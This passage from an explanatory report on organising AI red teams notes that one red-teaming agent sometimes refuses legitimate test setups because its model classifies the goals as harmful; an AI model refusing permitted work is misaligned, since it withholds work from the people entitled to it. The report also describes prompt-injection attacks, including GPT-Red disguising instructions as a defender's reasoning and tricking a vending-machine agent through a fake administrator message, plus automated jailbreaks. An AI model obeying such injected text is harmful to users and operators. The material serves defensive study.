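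This advantage shrinks as the team grows. A team of four contains six pairs of people, so everybody can know what everybody else is doing. A team of 20 contains 190 pairs and will probably split into groups, which then have to keep each other informed much as separate teams would. Two teams of ten with one contact between them have 91 pairs to maintain, which is more manageable, but everything that passes between the teams depends on that contact.

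### System-level and model-level testing

Majumdar and colleagues divide the work by level instead of by team. System-level ("macro") red teaming covers the seven stages of an AI system's life, from first idea to retirement. Model-level ("micro") red teaming examines the model within that system to find the limits of what it can do, unusual cases that reveal unexpected behaviour, and risks that come from the model itself.

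They don't assign the seven stages to model specialists or threat modellers. The table applies their levels to the email assistant, and its last column is a judgement about who could best answer each question.

| Level and stage | A question about the email assistant | Who could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| System: inception | Does this job need a language model at all? | The owner, with advice from both |
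| System: design | What could a stranger's text cause the other components to do? | Both |
| System: data | Could an outsider's email end up in the training data? | Both |
| System: development | Could someone have tampered with a software library or the model file? | Threat modeller |
| System: deployment | If an update fails, do the protections keep working? | Threat modeller |
| System: maintenance | Would anybody notice the model gradually getting worse? | Model specialist |
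| System: retirement | Do users' messages survive in old backups? | Threat modeller |
| Model | Which wording makes the model obey a stranger? | Model specialist |

Threat modellers do most of the system-level work, but they can't do all of it. If a company gave the system level to its security team and the model level to its AI team, the security team would have to judge whether someone had poisoned the training data and whether a slow change in the model's answers mattered.

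Testers at the two levels are supposed to share their findings through a formal exchange. If the system-level testers learn that the assistant will soon be able to open attachments, the model-level testers should start hiding instructions in attachments. If the model-level testers find that the model will write a web address chosen by a stranger, the system-level testers should reconsider every feature that loads web addresses. Majumdar and colleagues add a third, "meta" level for risks that arise from interactions, such as those among AI agents that work together.

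The paper proposes the framework but doesn't report a trial of it. It acknowledges that the framework would be hard to coordinate, and warns that security practices may not transfer well to systems that behave probabilistically and whose risks are partly social. Opponents of merging make a similar argument. The paper's most practical suggestion is that an organisation should first map its existing tests onto the levels, which would show an owner which rows of the table nobody covers.

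### Five ways to link two teams

Suppose a company has four people who test models and four who test software. The table shows estimates of how many working days a year the two teams together would spend on different links between them. The figures are illustrative and don't come from any organisation.

| Link | Cost in days | What it could catch | Closest reported example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threat model | 8 (one day each) | Tests that assume different attackers | Microsoft's AI red team describes all its attacks in one set of terms |
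| Common report format | 8 (five to design it, three to fill in the extra fields) | A minor flaw that supplies what another flaw needs | Majumdar and colleagues recommend standard templates but don't name a user |
| Joint triage of minor findings | 12 (four people for an hour a fortnight) | A chain whose links the teams have already found | Microsoft's red team passes some findings to a measurement team |
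| Cross-training | 40 (five days each) | A flaw that a tester overlooks because it belongs to the other field | NVIDIA's data scientists have earned CVE entries |
| Embedded member | 45 (one person for a day a week) | A missing link, while there is still time to look for it | Google's two red teams join forces for particular operations |

All five links together would take 113 days, or about 6% of the 1,800 days that eight people work in a year. The embedded member would also spend most of those 45 days testing, so the time lost would be less than 113 days. Links like these take little enough time to try before a reorganisation.

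The shared threat model should come first, because the two teams will otherwise judge severity differently at every triage meeting. The ontology that Bullwinkel and colleagues use would be a good template, since each entry connects the attacker, the weakness and the resulting harm.

An embedded member can also help look for a link that neither team has found, which joint triage can't do. She may lose touch with her own field if she stays with the other team too long, so the company should rotate the job.

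Five days of cross-training could teach a security engineer that one failed prompt proves little, and show her when to ask for help, but it won't make her a model specialist. People at NVIDIA learned much more than this, but they did so in a mixed team over a longer period. None of the organisations in the table has published how many extra flaws its arrangement found.

### A model trained to attack other models

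Automated attackers could change the balance between the two kinds of expertise. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as it uses for the later stages of training its recent GPT-5 models.

GPT-Red learned by attacking other models, called defenders. In each round, the training program chose a task for the defender, a goal for the attacker and a place for the attack, such as the body of one email. GPT-Red wrote an attack, tried it on the defender, read the result and revised it. The program rejected attacks that broke the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider couldn't reach. GPT-Red earned a reward if its final attack worked, and the defender earned one for resisting and completing its original task. Because both learned from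 the outcome, each faced a stronger opponent as training went on.

The researchers used several defenders because an attacker that faced only one tended to rely on a narrow set of tricks. Early in training, the attacker wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it learned to disguise its instructions as the defender's own reasoning, and the defender acted on them.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that, against GPT-5.1, the model succeeded in 84% of the scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection contest, compared with 13% for human red teamers. People had beaten an automated search in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the targets and scoring differed. Training explains only part of GPT-Red's lead. With a single attempt, an ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as people, and it did much better when it could try its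 attacks on the target first.

GPT-Red also attacked Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, made Vendy order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. The attack that worked on the real agent used fake details to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

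OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its other models, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that some of the strongest attacks still succeed just under 23% of the time against GPT-5.6, down from more than 90% against GPT-5. Somebody still has to decide which set of attacks resembles the threat to a particular product.

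GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images or several turns of conversation, and MIT Technology Review reports that it isn't very good at either. Wallace and colleagues say the contest doesn't show that GPT-Red is universally better than people, who may think of scenarios or types of attack that it wouldn't. OpenAI sometimes gives it an attack that a person invented and asks it for all the variations. The company is keeping GPT-Red for internal use, so the owner of our email assistant can't run it.

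### Hundreds of attacks in an afternoon

Organisations outside OpenAI can use a tool from the security company Dreadnode. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes the tool, an agent that takes instructions in plain English. It chooses from more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways of disguising a prompt, runs the attacks, scores the replies and writes up the results. In a demonstration on Llama Scout, an open model that Meta released in April 2025, one operator gave the agent 68 goals, such as getting the model to write ransomware. The agent carried out 674 attacks in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code.

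Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of 85%, which matches their 573 findings from 674 attacks. But they classify only 401 attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks and 20 as partial ones, and label the other 253 as refusals. At least 152 findings must therefore have come from attacks that the model refused. That is also the number of findings they rate as low severity, so the tool may have counted a reply as a success when it scored slightly above a threshold. A client who saw only the 85% would overestimate how often the attacks worked.

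They also claim that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours. The demonstration used only three attack methods, and they say a full assessment takes days. They didn't time people doing the same job by hand or compare the agent's choices with an expert's. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda said that skilled people still do better at new exploit chains, long sequences of reasoning and attacks with little history to learn from. He also said the agent sometimes refuses to set up a legitimate test because the model that runs it classifies the goal as harmful.

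Dheekonda hadn't coordinated disclosure with Meta before publishing the model's harmful outputs, according to Help Net Security. He is an experienced builder of security tools who helped create PyRIT, so his case is a small reason not to assume that security people will bring their field's disclosure habits with them.

Fast testing leaves a lot of findings to review. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 573 findings would take one person about 96 hours, 32 times as long as the test. Help Net Security concludes that the valuable skill is now triage, which means deciding which findings are a real risk for a particular product. For the email assistant, triage would require someone who knows what the assistant is allowed to do and someone who can tell a real failure from a scoring error.

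### What is left for people to do

These tools take over much of a model specialist's routine work, such as trying hundreds of wordings and connecting one attack program to another, but they don't remove the need for a specialist. OpenAI's researchers worked on GPT-Red for more than a year, and a user of Dreadnode's agent needs to understand scoring well enough to question the 85%. A cyber red team that has such a tool could probably manage with one model specialist where it might once have needed several.

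Threat modelling has changed less. People told GPT-Red what to steal from the vending machine business and where it could place its attack. Nobody asked it to work out who might want to steal from the business, or whether using a stolen password would be easier. Dreadnode's operator also supplied the goals, and the paper says people should keep deciding what to probe and how much risk is acceptable. As attacks take less effort, these decisions become a larger share of the work.

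Agents that test whole applications could eventually change that. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes how the company was already using automated red teaming on a complete product, a browser agent that can view pages, click and type for the user. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tests agents in simulated workplaces. Its automated attacker usually needed only two to five rounds to succeed against an agent that handled customer records, and no single type of attack worked best everywhere.

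In these tests and in the Vendy attack, the attacker's main route was still through material the model reads. A person looking for the contract would also try the file server. The 2026 incidents showed that AI agents can find and exploit ordinary software flaws, so an agent that searches both routes seems feasible. There is still little published evidence that such an agent can choose sensibly between them.

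### Which arrangement suits which organisation

A developer that releases a model without tools or access to anyone's data has little reason to merge its teams. Most of the testing is specialist work on the model, and the security team can protect the weights and the servers. The two teams need to meet regularly and agree on who the likely attackers are. Once the model can read email or run code, the developer also has an application to test.

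One combined team is usually better for an application, especially one like the email assistant, which reads text from strangers, holds private data and can send messages. The important flaws are likely to involve both the model and its permissions, and testers working side by side are more likely to notice the connection.

Access to the model's weights also affects the choice. An organisation that has them can keep a separate model team busy with gradient searches, backdoors and internal activations, and those specialists will learn more from one another than from a colleague who tests logins. A company that rents its model can't do most of this work. It would be better off with a single team of mostly threat modellers, including one person who understands prompt injection and can run the automated tools.

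The number of products determines whether a permanent team makes sense. If a thorough test takes four people three weeks, a company that tests one email assistant twice a year needs 24 person-weeks, or about half of one person's time. It should hire an outside firm with both kinds of expertise, or train one of its own security engineers and bring in a model specialist for each test. A company that tests 20 products once a year needs 240 person-weeks, which is enough work for a permanent team of five or six.

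A large organisation often has both teams already, with different managers and budgets. Merging them would be slow, and the combined team might be so big that it has to split again. The organisation would do better to start with a shared threat model and joint triage, leave routine tests with the teams that already run them, and bring people from both teams together for the few products where untrusted text can reach a system with access to private data.
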